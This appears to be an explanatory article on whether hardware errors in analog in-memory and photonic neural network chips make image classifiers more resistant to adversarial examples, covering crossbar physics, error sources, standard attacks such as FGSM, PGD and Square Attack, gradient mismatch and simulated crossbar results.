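# Hardware noise in analog in-memory and photonic neural networks as a defence against adversarial attacks

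## Analog hardware, adversarial attacks and the claim that joins them

Analog in-memory computing runs neural networks in the same memory that holds their weights, instead of moving the weights to a digital processor. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and computes sums by letting currents add up. Photonic processors do comparable sums with light. Engineers build both for speed and low energy use, but the results are rarely exactly equal to the mathematical ones, only close.

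An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a model gets it wrong, for example by altering a photograph of a ship until an image classifier labels it a truck. Since 2020, several research groups have reported that neural networks on analog hardware resist such attacks better than the same networks in exact software, and they attribute this to the hardware's errors. If they are right, a known weakness of these chips also serves as a built-in defence. The strength of any such defence depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the chip.

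### Multiplying with currents and with light

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix-vector multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of input numbers (a vector) by a grid of trained weights (a matrix), so each result is a weighted sum of the inputs, y_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij. It then passes the results on, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) counted about 14,000 matrix-vector multiplications for a single small image in ResNet-32, a classifier with only 360,000 weights. The count is high because the network applies the same matrices at many places in the image.

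A digital chip keeps the weights in memory and computes in a separate processor, so it constantly has to move data between the two. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the computer architecture that separates the two units. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, describe it as the main limit on processing time and energy in data-heavy work. Inference, the everyday use of a trained model, can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost at scale, according to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*.

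A crossbar avoids most of this traffic. It is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a programmable memory device at each crossing. To multiply, the chip applies one voltage to each row. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to the voltage on its row times its own conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that enter the same column add up. The current at the foot of column j is therefore

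I_j = Σ_i V_i G_ij

which is the weighted sum from before, with voltages V for the inputs and conductances G for the weights. Take a column of two devices with conductances of 50 and 5 microsiemens, on rows at 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The first device contributes 5 microamperes, the second contributes 1, and the column delivers 6. All columns do this at once, so a grid of 256 by 256 devices carries out 65,536 multiplications, and the additions that go with them, in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so chips put a negative weight on a separate device and subtract its current. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and the output currents back into digital numbers.

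IBM Research built a chip on this principle with 64 cores, each a crossbar of 256 by 256 cells. The cells use phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline and how much amorphous. The chip reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes that is also used in much of the research on adversarial attacks. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*, a paper by the chip's designers, puts the effective precision of a multiplication at only 3 to 4 bits, or roughly 8 to 16 distinguishable levels.

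The energy savings have limits too. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), operations such as normalisation and attention can reduce the savings if they force data to switch frequently between analog and digital form. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", the point at which the analog-to-digital converters use more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself.

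For security, the imprecision matters more. Aktukmak and Roberts (2026) point out in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators* that each memory cell is noisy and holds only a few levels, so designers often split one weight across several cells, like the digits of a number. Even then, some errors remain. Some are the same in every computation, and others change each time. When engineers program a trained network onto a chip, the conductances miss their targets by amounts that vary from device to device. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that a trained network's weights can't simply be copied from one piece of hardware to the next, because the network needs at least some fine-tuning on the system that will run it. Rasch and colleagues are more hopeful. They retrained eleven networks once against generic simulated errors, with no data about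 any particular chip, and brought five of them to within 1% of their software accuracy. On either view, someone with the weight file does not have an exact copy of the network that runs on the chip.

Light can do the same sum. In one common design, each input sets the brightness of a beam, an adjustable element lets through a fraction of its light, which represents the weight, and a photodetector collects several beams and produces a current proportional to their total. Other designs split and recombine beams in a mesh of interferometers, where the phase settings act as the weights. Some optical processors hold no trained weights. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021), from Purdue University, describes a defence in which an optical processor applies a fixed random transformation as an extra layer in a network.

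### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small changes that an attacker has chosen to be as damaging as possible, and that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the formal version. Let a classifier f assign a score f_k(x) to each class k and choose the class with the highest score. For an image x of true class y, which the classifier gets right, a second image x̂ is an adversarial example if

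argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y and ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and if x̂ is still a valid image. The second condition caps the change to any single input value, and its bound ε is the perturbation budget. Ordinary images store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often give ε in steps of 1/255. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to four steps, which is hard to notice by eye.

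Changes this small can matter because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes n = 3,072 input values. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, a weighted sum over all of them shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. For ε = 1/255 the shift is about 12m, as much as switching a dozen inputs with average-size weights from zero to full strength. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had size m and each value moved up or down at random, the typical shift would be only about 0.2m. A network can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error and still fail on a tiny change chosen by an attacker.

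To aim the change in a full network, the attacker uses the gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every input value, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value changes, and software can compute it in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in a single step:

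x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this one step with ε = 0.25 drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%.

A single step is crude, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) )

Here Π projects the image back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's result depends on the starting point. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, and PGD became a standard test of robustness.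 The conjecture assumes the attacker has the gradient of the network under attack. If that network runs on an analog chip and the attacker takes the gradient from an exact software version, a failed PGD attack is much weaker evidence of robustness.

Query attacks use only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues changes the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels, up to the limit of the budget, and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to a mistake. Because it uses no gradients, it also works against models with gradient masking, which appear robust only because their gradients are useless or misleading to the attacker.

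*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) introduced the OnePixel attack, which changes one pixel by any amount. It searches for the pixel's position and colour with differential evolution, which produces 400 new candidates per round and keeps the better of each candidate and its predecessor. The attack limits the number of changed pixels, not the size of the change, so ε does not apply to it. On the original CIFAR-10 images, its success rate was 23% to 35%, depending on the network.

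### What the attacker knows

The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge range from white-box, where the attacker knows the model, to black-box, where the attacker does not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses both terms, and slides by Vassilev, a co-author, include a gray-box level. Analog hardware needs a finer scale, since the attacker may know everything about the trained network and nothing about the chip.

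| What the attacker has | Typical attack | What can still go wrong for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Query attack, such as Square or OnePixel | Noise in the outputs can hide small improvements |
| The weights but not the hardware | FGSM or PGD on exact software, with the result then shown to the chip | The gradient belongs to a slightly different network |
| An approximate model of the hardware | PGD through a simulation of the chip | The simulation may not match this particular chip |
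| The chip itself | PGD that uses the chip's own results at each step | Random errors change from run to run |

Attacks in the second row are transferred attacks, which the attacker computes on one model and uses against another. The third and fourth rows are hardware-in-the-loop attacks. Adaptive attacks, in the strict sense, are those the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, and they belong in the last row. Query attacks can belong in more than one row. An attacker may run the Square Attack against an exact software copy and then use the finished image on the chip, or may query the chip directly. The search accounts for the chip's errors only in the second case.

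The labels in the literature do not match these rows. At Yale, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, call an attack black-box when they compute it on the software network and apply it to the crossbar, and reserve "white-box" for attacks computed on the crossbar version. The Purdue researchers call attacks white-box even when the attacker is unaware of the hardware. The two groups' "white-box" results can therefore describe attackers with quite different knowledge.

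### Two papers in August 2020

Before 2020, engineers treated crossbar errors as a problem to fix, by modelling them, retraining networks to cope with them and designing circuits to compensate. In August 2020, groups at Yale and Purdue posted papers within days of each other on how the same errors affect adversarial attacks. Abhiroop Bhattacharjee and Priyadarshini Panda at Yale wrote that the field had always "devalued" these imperfections. Their main finding was that a network on crossbar hardware is less accurate on ordinary images than the same network in software but more robust to adversarial ones, by margins they put above 10 to 20 percentage points. The Purdue paper, *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined whether analog computing could defend against adversarial attacks. Both groups worked with simulated crossbars, and each presented its work as the first on the subject.

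Part of the appeal was that the protection seemed to come with hardware people already wanted for its efficiency. Most defences need extra computation, special training or both, but the Yale group stressed that this one needed no additional optimisation.

The two groups also gave much the same explanation. An attacker who computes the gradient on the exact network gets a direction that is slightly wrong for the network as the chip runs it, and this gradient mismatch weakens the attack. Bhattacharjee and Panda called the effect gradient obfuscation and counted it as a defence, although researchers who study attacks had learned to distrust it. Eight months earlier, Andriushchenko and colleagues had written that gradient obfuscation or masking is often why models that look robust later turn out not to be. The Purdue group's follow-up paper of 2021 acknowledged that the group's original gain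 shrank significantly once the attacker had full access to the hardware.

The mismatch is one of several effects that could raise a network's measured resistance, and published claims often don't separate them. Some chips make a new random error at every computation, so an image that fools the network once may not fool it the next time, even if the attacker's gradient was good. Outsiders may not know a chip's exact conductances, but this protects the network only while the values stay secret. Engineers also often train networks for analog hardware with simulated errors, and this hardware-aware training may make the network more resistant on a digital chip too.

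Experiments usually report adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Suppose for simplicity that the network gives the same answer every time, and let R be the share of test images for which it is right on the image and on every permitted change to it. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, but it cannot produce ones that do not. So the adversarial accuracy A that any one attack yields satisfies

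A ≥ R

and a rise in A has two possible causes. Either R has gone up, which means that the network is harder to fool, or the attack has become worse at finding mistakes that are still there. The levels of attacker knowledge offer a way to tell these apart. A gain in R should survive when the attacker moves from the exact weights to a model of the hardware and then to the chip itself. A gain that comes from attacking with the wrong tools should shrink along the way.

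## Fixed errors and fresh noise in analog and optical hardware

A fixed error is the same every time a calculation is repeated, though it can vary with the input. For example, a crossbar column might have two devices that should have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens (µS), on rows at 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Each device should pass 2 microamperes (µA), so the column should deliver 4 µA. If programming errors leave the devices at 11 and 19 µS, the column delivers 0.2 × 11 + 0.1 × 19 = 4.1 µA every time. If the two voltages are swapped, the correct result is 5 µA and the column delivers 4.9 µA, so the error changes from +0.1 to −0.1 µA.

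Conductances also fluctuate slightly from read to read. Suppose the two conductances vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 µS. The current then has a standard deviation of about 0.045 µA, and three reads in a row might give 4.13, 4.06 and 4.11 µA. This is fresh noise, a random error that takes a new value at each computation. Averaging a hundred independent reads cuts the spread to a tenth, but the average still approaches 4.1 µA rather than 4 µA.

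For a whole crossbar, let x stand for the input voltages, G for the conductances the engineers asked for and y(t) for the output currents at time t. Then

y(t) = (G + ΔG_prog + ΔG_read(t)) x + n_out(t)

Here ΔG_prog is the programming error, ΔG_read(t) is the fluctuation of the conductances during a read, and n_out(t) is the noise added by the circuits at the foot of each column. The two conductance errors multiply the input, so a row at zero volts adds no such error, and doubling all the voltages doubles it. n_out does not depend on x, so it is as large for a blank image as for a bright one.

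Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, call fixed errors "non-recurrent" and fresh noise "recurrent". One caption in their paper describes read noise as independent of the input. That can be true of the fluctuation in conductance, but not of the resulting current error, which is that fluctuation multiplied by the input voltage. *LionHeart* (2024) gives a fuller version of the formula that adds input noise and functions for the converters at both ends of the array.

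### Where crossbar errors come from

Rasch and colleagues list several sources of programming error: random effects during the physical switching of a device, uneven material, and manufacturing differences between devices. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, put the combined inaccuracy of writing and reading at 1% to 10% of the target conductance for existing devices. They also list defective devices that are stuck at one value. These can't be set to their targets, so their errors can be far larger than those of working devices.

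Wire resistance causes a different fixed error. Each stretch of wire lowers the voltage as current flows through it, so a device far from the driver receives less than the chip applied. Engineers call this loss IR drop, because it equals the current (I) times the resistance (R). The driver and sensing circuits have resistance too. In crossbars without a transistor at each crossing, current also leaks through unselected devices along sneak paths, as *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

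Luquin, Mackin and colleagues at IBM measured how much each of these circuit effects contributes in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025). They simulated a single column of 512 rows in full circuit detail, with random weights and inputs, and found that the spread of the errors was 2.54% of the spread of the correct results. A simplified model with only IR drop gave 2.31%, and adding two smaller effects brought it to 2.51%. The transistor that switches each cell takes a little of the voltage, and the amplifier that should hold the foot of the column at 400 millivolts lets it deviate by a few millivolts. All of these errors repeat exactly when the weights and inputs repeat.

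When Luquin and colleagues added the read noise of phase-change memory, it contributed about as much error as IR drop. Together they produced more error than either one alone but less than twice as much, as expected of independent errors, which combine to about 1.4 times either one when they are equal in size.

Read noise consists mainly of 1/f noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, and random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between a few distinct values. Luquin and colleagues measured real phase-change devices and found 1/f noise. Devices with higher conductance had more noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to their signal, and short reads were noisier than long ones. IBM's design encodes each input as the length of a pulse, up to 127 nanoseconds, so the size of the input also affects how much the conductance appears to fluctuate. Because the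 largest 1/f fluctuations are slow, reads in quick succession share some of the same error, and averaging a hundred of them helps less than it did in the two-device example.

At the bottom of the column, the amplifiers add noise and the converter adds a rounding error. An 8-bit converter has at most 256 levels and always rounds the same current to the same level. The converter in IBM's design counts pulses and loses any charge left over when the count stops, normally less than one count. In a faster mode, which counts each pulse in the first phase as eight, the loss can reach eight counts, and the error at the converter's output is 2.62 times as large. Converters also give the same reading for any current above their maximum.

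Drift is the slow change of a conductance after programming. Some of it is common to all devices, and the rest varies between them. *AnalogNets* (2021) notes that the chip can correct much of the common part by multiplying its outputs by a scaling factor, but not the differences between devices. Rasch and colleagues simulated the effect on a ResNet-32 that they had not retrained for the hardware. The network misclassified 5.80% of CIFAR-10 test images in software, 11.68% on the simulated chip an hour after programming, and 15.21% after a year.

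Rasch and colleagues put the total error of a matrix-vector multiplication at about 15% of the correct result, mostly because of programming error and drift. Luquin and colleagues got 2.54% from circuit simulations that included neither.

### The non-ideality factor

Purdue researchers introduced a single number for the gap between a crossbar's ideal and actual output. Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *GENIEx*, define the non-ideality factor as

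NF = (I_ideal − I_actual) / I_ideal

In the two-device column, the factor is (4 − 4.1)/4 = −0.025. A positive factor means the current is too low, an effect of resistance in the wires and circuits.

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, a later version of the Purdue paper from August 2020, average this factor over many outputs. NVM stands for non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Their three simulated crossbars differ in size and in ON resistance, the lowest resistance to which a device can be set:

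| Crossbar | ON resistance | Non-ideality factor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 300 kΩ | 0.07 |
| 32 × 32 | 100 kΩ | 0.14 |
| 64 × 64 | 100 kΩ | 0.26 |

This happens because the devices in a column act as parallel resistors, so adding more lowers their combined resistance. If all 64 devices are at 100 kΩ, their combined resistance is about 1,560 Ω. A 500 Ω sensing circuit in series with them, one of the values that Chakraborty and colleagues use, takes 500/2,060 of the voltage, or 24%. With 32 devices the combined resistance doubles and the loss falls to 14%. With 64 devices at 300 kΩ the loss is 10%. These rough figures ignore the wires and assume that every device is at its lowest resistance, yet they come close to the simulated ones. Larger arrays also have longer wires, which adds to the loss. A small ratio between a device's highest and lowest conductance makes the factor worse too, because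 even devices that should be "off" let a good deal of current through.

The factor can understate damage because it has a sign. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so it could be near zero even when random programming errors are large. It can also overstate damage, since one multiplication would correct outputs that were all exactly 26% too low. The harm to a network comes from losses that vary with the data. Chakraborty and colleagues found such variation in circuit simulations, where combinations of voltages and conductances with nearly the same ideal current gave a range of actual currents.

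Some of this variation comes from the devices themselves. In the device model that the Purdue group used, current rises faster than voltage, so the product of voltage and conductance is only an approximation. This raises the current while wire resistance lowers it, and the factor can drop below zero. Chakraborty and colleagues call the errors from resistances "linear" because any network of plain resistors still produces a weighted sum, but with different weights. They call the effects of transistors and devices "non-linear" because no single set of weights describes them. The distinction depends on the design. In IBM's crossbar, pulses of different lengths end at different times, and Luquin and colleagues describe IR drop there as non-linear and dependent on all the inputs at once.

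The effect of IR drop also depends on the hardware's design. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (2026) treats IR drop and converter rounding in resistive memory as design trade-offs, where smaller arrays and finer converters reduce the errors. In simulations of the same kind of memory, *Joint Hardware-Workload Co-Optimization for In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) found that short-term noise affected accuracy on ordinary inputs more than IR drop did.

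### Three ways to simulate the errors

Most experiments on adversarial attacks use simulated hardware, and the method of simulation determines which errors they include.

One approach is to solve the circuit's equations. In *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) simulated a crossbar with resistances of 1,000 Ω each for the drivers and sensing circuits, and wire resistances of 5 Ω per cell along the rows and 10 Ω along the columns. They used Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws to calculate a new conductance matrix G′, which gives the imperfect crossbar's output by ordinary multiplication. They also varied the devices' conductances at random, with a standard deviation of 10%, to represent manufacturing differences. The simulated chip is then equivalent to a network with different weights.

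The equations are harder to solve when devices are non-linear, so GENIEx instead trains a small neural network to predict the result. The Purdue group first ran a standard circuit simulator on many combinations of voltages and conductances. For a 64 × 64 crossbar, the network takes the 64 voltages and 4,096 conductances as inputs, has one hidden layer of 500 units, and predicts the ratio of ideal to actual current for each of the 64 columns. To simulate a multiplication, a computer calculates the exact result and divides it by the predicted ratios. Predicting the current directly would have required the network to learn multiplication, which Chakraborty and colleagues say is difficult for such networks.

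GENIEx predicted the non-ideality factor with errors 7 times smaller than those of a resistance-only model at a supply of 0.25 volts, and about 13 times smaller at 0.5 volts. The resistance-only model also overestimated the accuracy loss of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by about 12 percentage points, because it left out the non-linearity that offsets part of the wire loss.

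GENIEx gives the same output whenever the voltages and conductances are the same, so the Purdue crossbars have fixed errors and no fresh noise. Any robustness they show cannot come from randomness during inference.

A third method fits probability distributions to measurements of a real chip. Lammie and colleagues take the standard deviation of the programming error from a curve over weight values, and that of the read noise from a table over conductances. They model both errors, and the output noise they add to each column, as Gaussian (bell-shaped). Their simulation draws the programming errors once, when it "writes" the weights, and redraws the fresh noise for every small batch of images. On the real chip the noise changes more often, at every multiplication.

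Statistical models can treat fixed errors as fresh noise. Lammie and colleagues assume that IR drop and sneak paths are small on their chip and include them in the random output noise, although both have the same effect each time for a given input. Joshi and colleagues combine writing and reading errors in one random term, which they redraw at every training pass. This is a reasonable way to prepare a network for a chip whose exact errors are still unknown. It would be misleading as a simulation of an attack on one finished chip, because it turns a fixed error into noise that the chip does not have.

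The assumed wire resistances also differ. *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training* (2024), whose model is based on measurements of a million phase-change devices, uses 0.35 Ω between neighbouring cells. GENIEx uses 2.5 Ω, and the Yale group uses 10 Ω for column wires. These resistances are not directly comparable because the array sizes differ too, with 512 rows in the 2024 model and 16 to 64 in the Yale and Purdue work. Still, the crossbar in one paper may be much less accurate than the crossbar in another.

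### Errors in optical processors

Each interferometer in a mesh splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. The delay, or phase θ, determines how the light divides between two outputs. In an ideal device, one output receives a share of sin²(θ/2), so θ = π/2 sends half the light each way. If the phase is 0.1 radian too large, that output receives 55% instead.

The splitters are imperfect as well, and light passes through many of them. According to *Accurate Self-Configuration of Rectangular Multiport Interferometers* (2021), the errors add in quadrature (as the square root of the sum of their squares), and the total relative error of a mesh with N inputs is

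E = √(2N) · σ

where σ is the error of a single splitter, typically about 2% in silicon. For N = 64 this gives 23%, and for N = 256 it gives 45%. The same paper presents a way to set the phases so that they compensate for much of the error. Large meshes remain difficult. *Asymptotically Fault-Tolerant Programmable Photonics* (2021) argues that optical networks need more than 100 inputs to have a significant advantage over electronics, and that meshes of this size are especially sensitive to manufacturing errors.

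Many chips set the phases with tiny heaters, and heat from one heater affects its neighbours. *Addressing the programming challenges of practical interferometric mesh based optical processors* (2023) describes how hard it is to keep one phase shifter within 2 degrees of its target temperature while a neighbour a few thousandths of a millimetre away changes by up to 43 degrees. This thermal crosstalk is largely predictable, so engineers can correct for it. In *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022), researchers measured how strongly each heater in the transmitter, the part of the chip that encodes the input in light, affected the others. They then aimed for a phase of 0.5π in one channel over 500 trials, with random settings on the other channels. The measured phase was 0.493π ± 0.015π before correction and 0.501π ± 0.003π after it. A transmitter's settings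 change with the input, so its crosstalk does too, but the same input should produce nearly the same error each time.

Other optical designs share the problems of crossbars. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor whose weights are phase-change elements that act on light. Transferring trained weights to it causes programming errors, and converting signals between light and electricity after each layer adds further errors. The paper uses "static noise" to mean differences between an optical network and its digital model that do not change over time.

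Optical processors also have a source of fresh noise that better manufacturing cannot remove. The number of photons from an ordinary laser that reach a detector in a given time varies randomly around its average. This variation is called shot noise, and its standard deviation is √N for an average of N photons. The standard deviation is therefore 1% of the signal with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100, so dimming the laser to save energy reduces precision.

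Subtraction makes this worse in designs that represent negative weights as the difference between two detector readings, because the signals cancel but the noise does not. If the two detectors receive 10,000 and 9,900 photons on average, the difference averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 141.

The detector's electronics add noise that is present even in the dark. For a detector that receives N photons on average, the total variance is

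σ² = N + σ_det²

where σ_det is the electronic noise, expressed in photons. Electronic noise dominates in dim light and shot noise in bright light. In terms of the crossbar formula, detector noise behaves like n_out, while shot noise falls between n_out and the conductance errors, since it grows with the signal but only as its square root. Some light sources fluctuate more than a laser. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the strong fluctuations of such "chaotic" light on purpose, as a source of random numbers for networks that estimate their own uncertainty.

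### A different network or a randomised one

| Error | Same result when the computation is repeated? | Dependence on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error, stuck device | Yes, until someone reprograms the chip | Proportional to the input on that row |
| IR drop, device non-linearity | Yes | Can depend on all inputs together |
| Converter rounding | Yes, for the same current | Depends on the output current |
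| Phase error, imperfect splitter | Yes, while the temperature is stable | Proportional to the light that passes through |
| Drift | Nearly, over seconds; no, over days | Proportional to the input on that row |
| Read noise | No | Grows with the input on that row |
| Amplifier and detector noise | No | None |
| Shot noise | No | Grows with the square root of the light |

Suppose the two-device column classifies an input as "cat" if the current is above 4.05 µA and "dog" if it is below. Exact software calculates 4 µA and outputs "dog". A chip with only the programming error produces 4.1 µA and outputs "cat" on every run. If the chip also has read noise, it outputs "cat" in about 87% of runs and "dog" in the other 13%.

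A chip with only fixed errors runs a deterministic network that differs from the software version. This network has its own gradient and its own adversarial examples, which may differ from those of the software version. For each image, it either is or is not vulnerable within a given perturbation budget. Fixed errors give no inherent protection against attacks in general, but they may protect against examples that an attacker prepared for the software version.

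Fresh noise makes the network a randomised one. For an image x with true label y, the relevant quantity is now a probability,

p(x) = P[ f(x; θ + Δ + ξ) = y ]

where θ stands for the trained weights, Δ for the fixed errors and ξ for the noise, which takes a new value in each run. An attacked image might fool the chip in 60% of runs, and an experiment that shows it to the chip once records either a success or a failure. The inequality A ≥ R, which assumed that the network gives the same answer every time, no longer applies directly. An experimenter has to decide how many runs to count and whether one wrong answer among them is enough.

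Whether an error counts as fixed depends on how long the attack takes. Drift acts as a fixed error during an attack that takes a minute, but the error changes during one that takes a week. The slow part of 1/f noise falls somewhere between fixed error and fresh noise.

Each chip also has its own programming errors, even if the weights are the same. These errors are random in that nobody could have predicted them, but they stay fixed on any one chip, and someone with enough access can measure them. That person can also measure how large the fresh noise usually is, but can't predict its value in the next run.

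## Attacks computed on an exact copy of the network

An attack computed on an exact software copy of a network is less effective on an analog chip because of gradient mismatch, the difference between the software's gradient and the chip's. Gradient mismatch also occurs on digital hardware. *Overcoming Challenges in Fixed Point Training of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) used the term for low-precision training, where software computes the gradient of a smooth function but the hardware runs a stepped version of it.

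### How much of an attack survives

A small change δ to the input raises a network's loss by about Σ_i δ_i g_i, where g is the gradient. An FGSM step raises it by ε Σ|g_i|, the most that the budget allows. An attacker without the chip has to take the signs from the software gradient, but the chip's loss follows the chip's own gradient. The increase is therefore

ΔL_chip ≈ ε Σ_i sign(g_software,i) · g_chip,i

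which can't exceed ε Σ|g_chip,i|, the increase that the chip's own gradient would give. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this kind of expression for attacks that an attacker computes on any one model and uses against another. They also treated budgets that limit the overall length of the change instead of each value separately. In that case the share of the effect that survives is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

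Take an invented network with four inputs:

g_software = (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05)

g_chip = (0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.02)

Using the copy's gradient, the attacker raises the first, third and fourth inputs by ε and lowers the second by ε. This increases the chip's loss by ε × (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.02) = 1.22ε. With the chip's own gradient, the attacker would have lowered the third input too and increased the loss by 1.42ε. The attack computed on the copy therefore achieves 86% of the possible increase.

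All of the loss comes from the third input, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. The software gradient is also off by 0.1 for the first two inputs, but their signs are correct, so these errors don't weaken the attack. In general, the surviving share is 1 − 2w, where w is the fraction of Σ|g_chip,i| that belongs to inputs with the wrong sign. In the example, w is 0.1/1.42, or 7%. To halve an attack's effect, the chip's errors would have to reverse signs that account for a quarter of this sum. Small gradient values change sign most easily, and they contribute least to the attack.

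PGD takes many steps, but in a transferred attack every gradient comes from the software network. Extra steps therefore bring the image closer to the worst case for that network and don't correct for the chip's fixed errors.

### Small budgets and deep networks

A 14% smaller increase in loss matters only when an attack is close to the threshold for misclassification. Suppose the chip misclassifies the example input once its loss has risen by 0.005. At a budget of 1/255, the attack with the software gradient raises the loss by 1.22/255, or 0.0048, and fails, while the attack with the chip's gradient raises it by 0.0056 and succeeds. At 2/255 both succeed, with increases of 0.0096 and 0.0111. For this input, the mismatch changes the outcome only if the budget is between about 0.90/255 and 1.05/255.

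Each image has its own threshold, so an experiment on thousands of images measures how many of them have the budget inside that narrow range. Few attacks of any kind succeed when the budget is very small, and nearly all succeed when it is large. The measured gain should therefore peak at an intermediate budget and shrink towards zero as the budget grows.

How far an adversarial image lies past the boundary between two classes also depends on the attack's goal. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible from attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The second kind produces images just past the boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary can make the classification correct again. Images from the first kind transfer better to other networks.

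Mismatch also grows with depth. Software computes the gradient backwards from the last layer to the first, so the gradient with respect to the input comes last. *Overcoming Challenges in Fixed Point Training of Deep Convolutional Networks* explains that every layer on the way adds its own error. In a small network with three hidden layers and low-precision activations, *BinaryDuo* (2020) found that the cosine similarity between the usual backpropagated gradient and a reference gradient fell with distance from the last layer. As a rough illustration, if each of twenty layers independently turned the gradient by an angle with a cosine of 0.98, the overall cosine would be about 0.67.

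*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) found that, in the forward pass, the gap between a digital model's predicted output and the physical system's actual output grows exponentially with depth. In a network that sets negative values to zero, this gap also affects the gradient. If a unit's sum is −0.02 in software but +0.03 on the chip, the unit is active only on the chip, and the software gradient leaves out everything that passes through it.

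### Simulated crossbars against an attacker who ignores them

Roy and colleagues tested how well software attacks work on their three simulated crossbars, which have non-ideality factors of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.26. They trained a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The number in each network's name is how many layers it has. The attacks used 10,000 test images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,000 for ImageNet.

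In what they call non-adaptive attacks, the attacker assumes that the network runs on exact digital hardware. The paper includes three of these:

- In the white-box attack, the attacker has the exact weights and runs PGD for 30 steps.
- In the ensemble attack, the attacker has no weights. They send images to the exact software network, record its output scores, train three ResNets of different depths to imitate it, and run PGD against the three imitations together.
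- In the Square Attack, the attacker sends up to 1,000 queries per image (500 for ImageNet) to the exact software network.

The table gives the adversarial accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in percent, with its accuracy on ordinary images in the first row.

| Attack | Exact software | Crossbar, factor 0.07 | Crossbar, factor 0.14 | Crossbar, factor 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44 | 90.35 | 90.42 | 88.34 |
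| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.64 | 17.56 | 46.12 | 54.98 |
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 8.51 | 17.22 |
| Ensemble PGD, 4/255 | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 |
| Square, 4/255 | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 |

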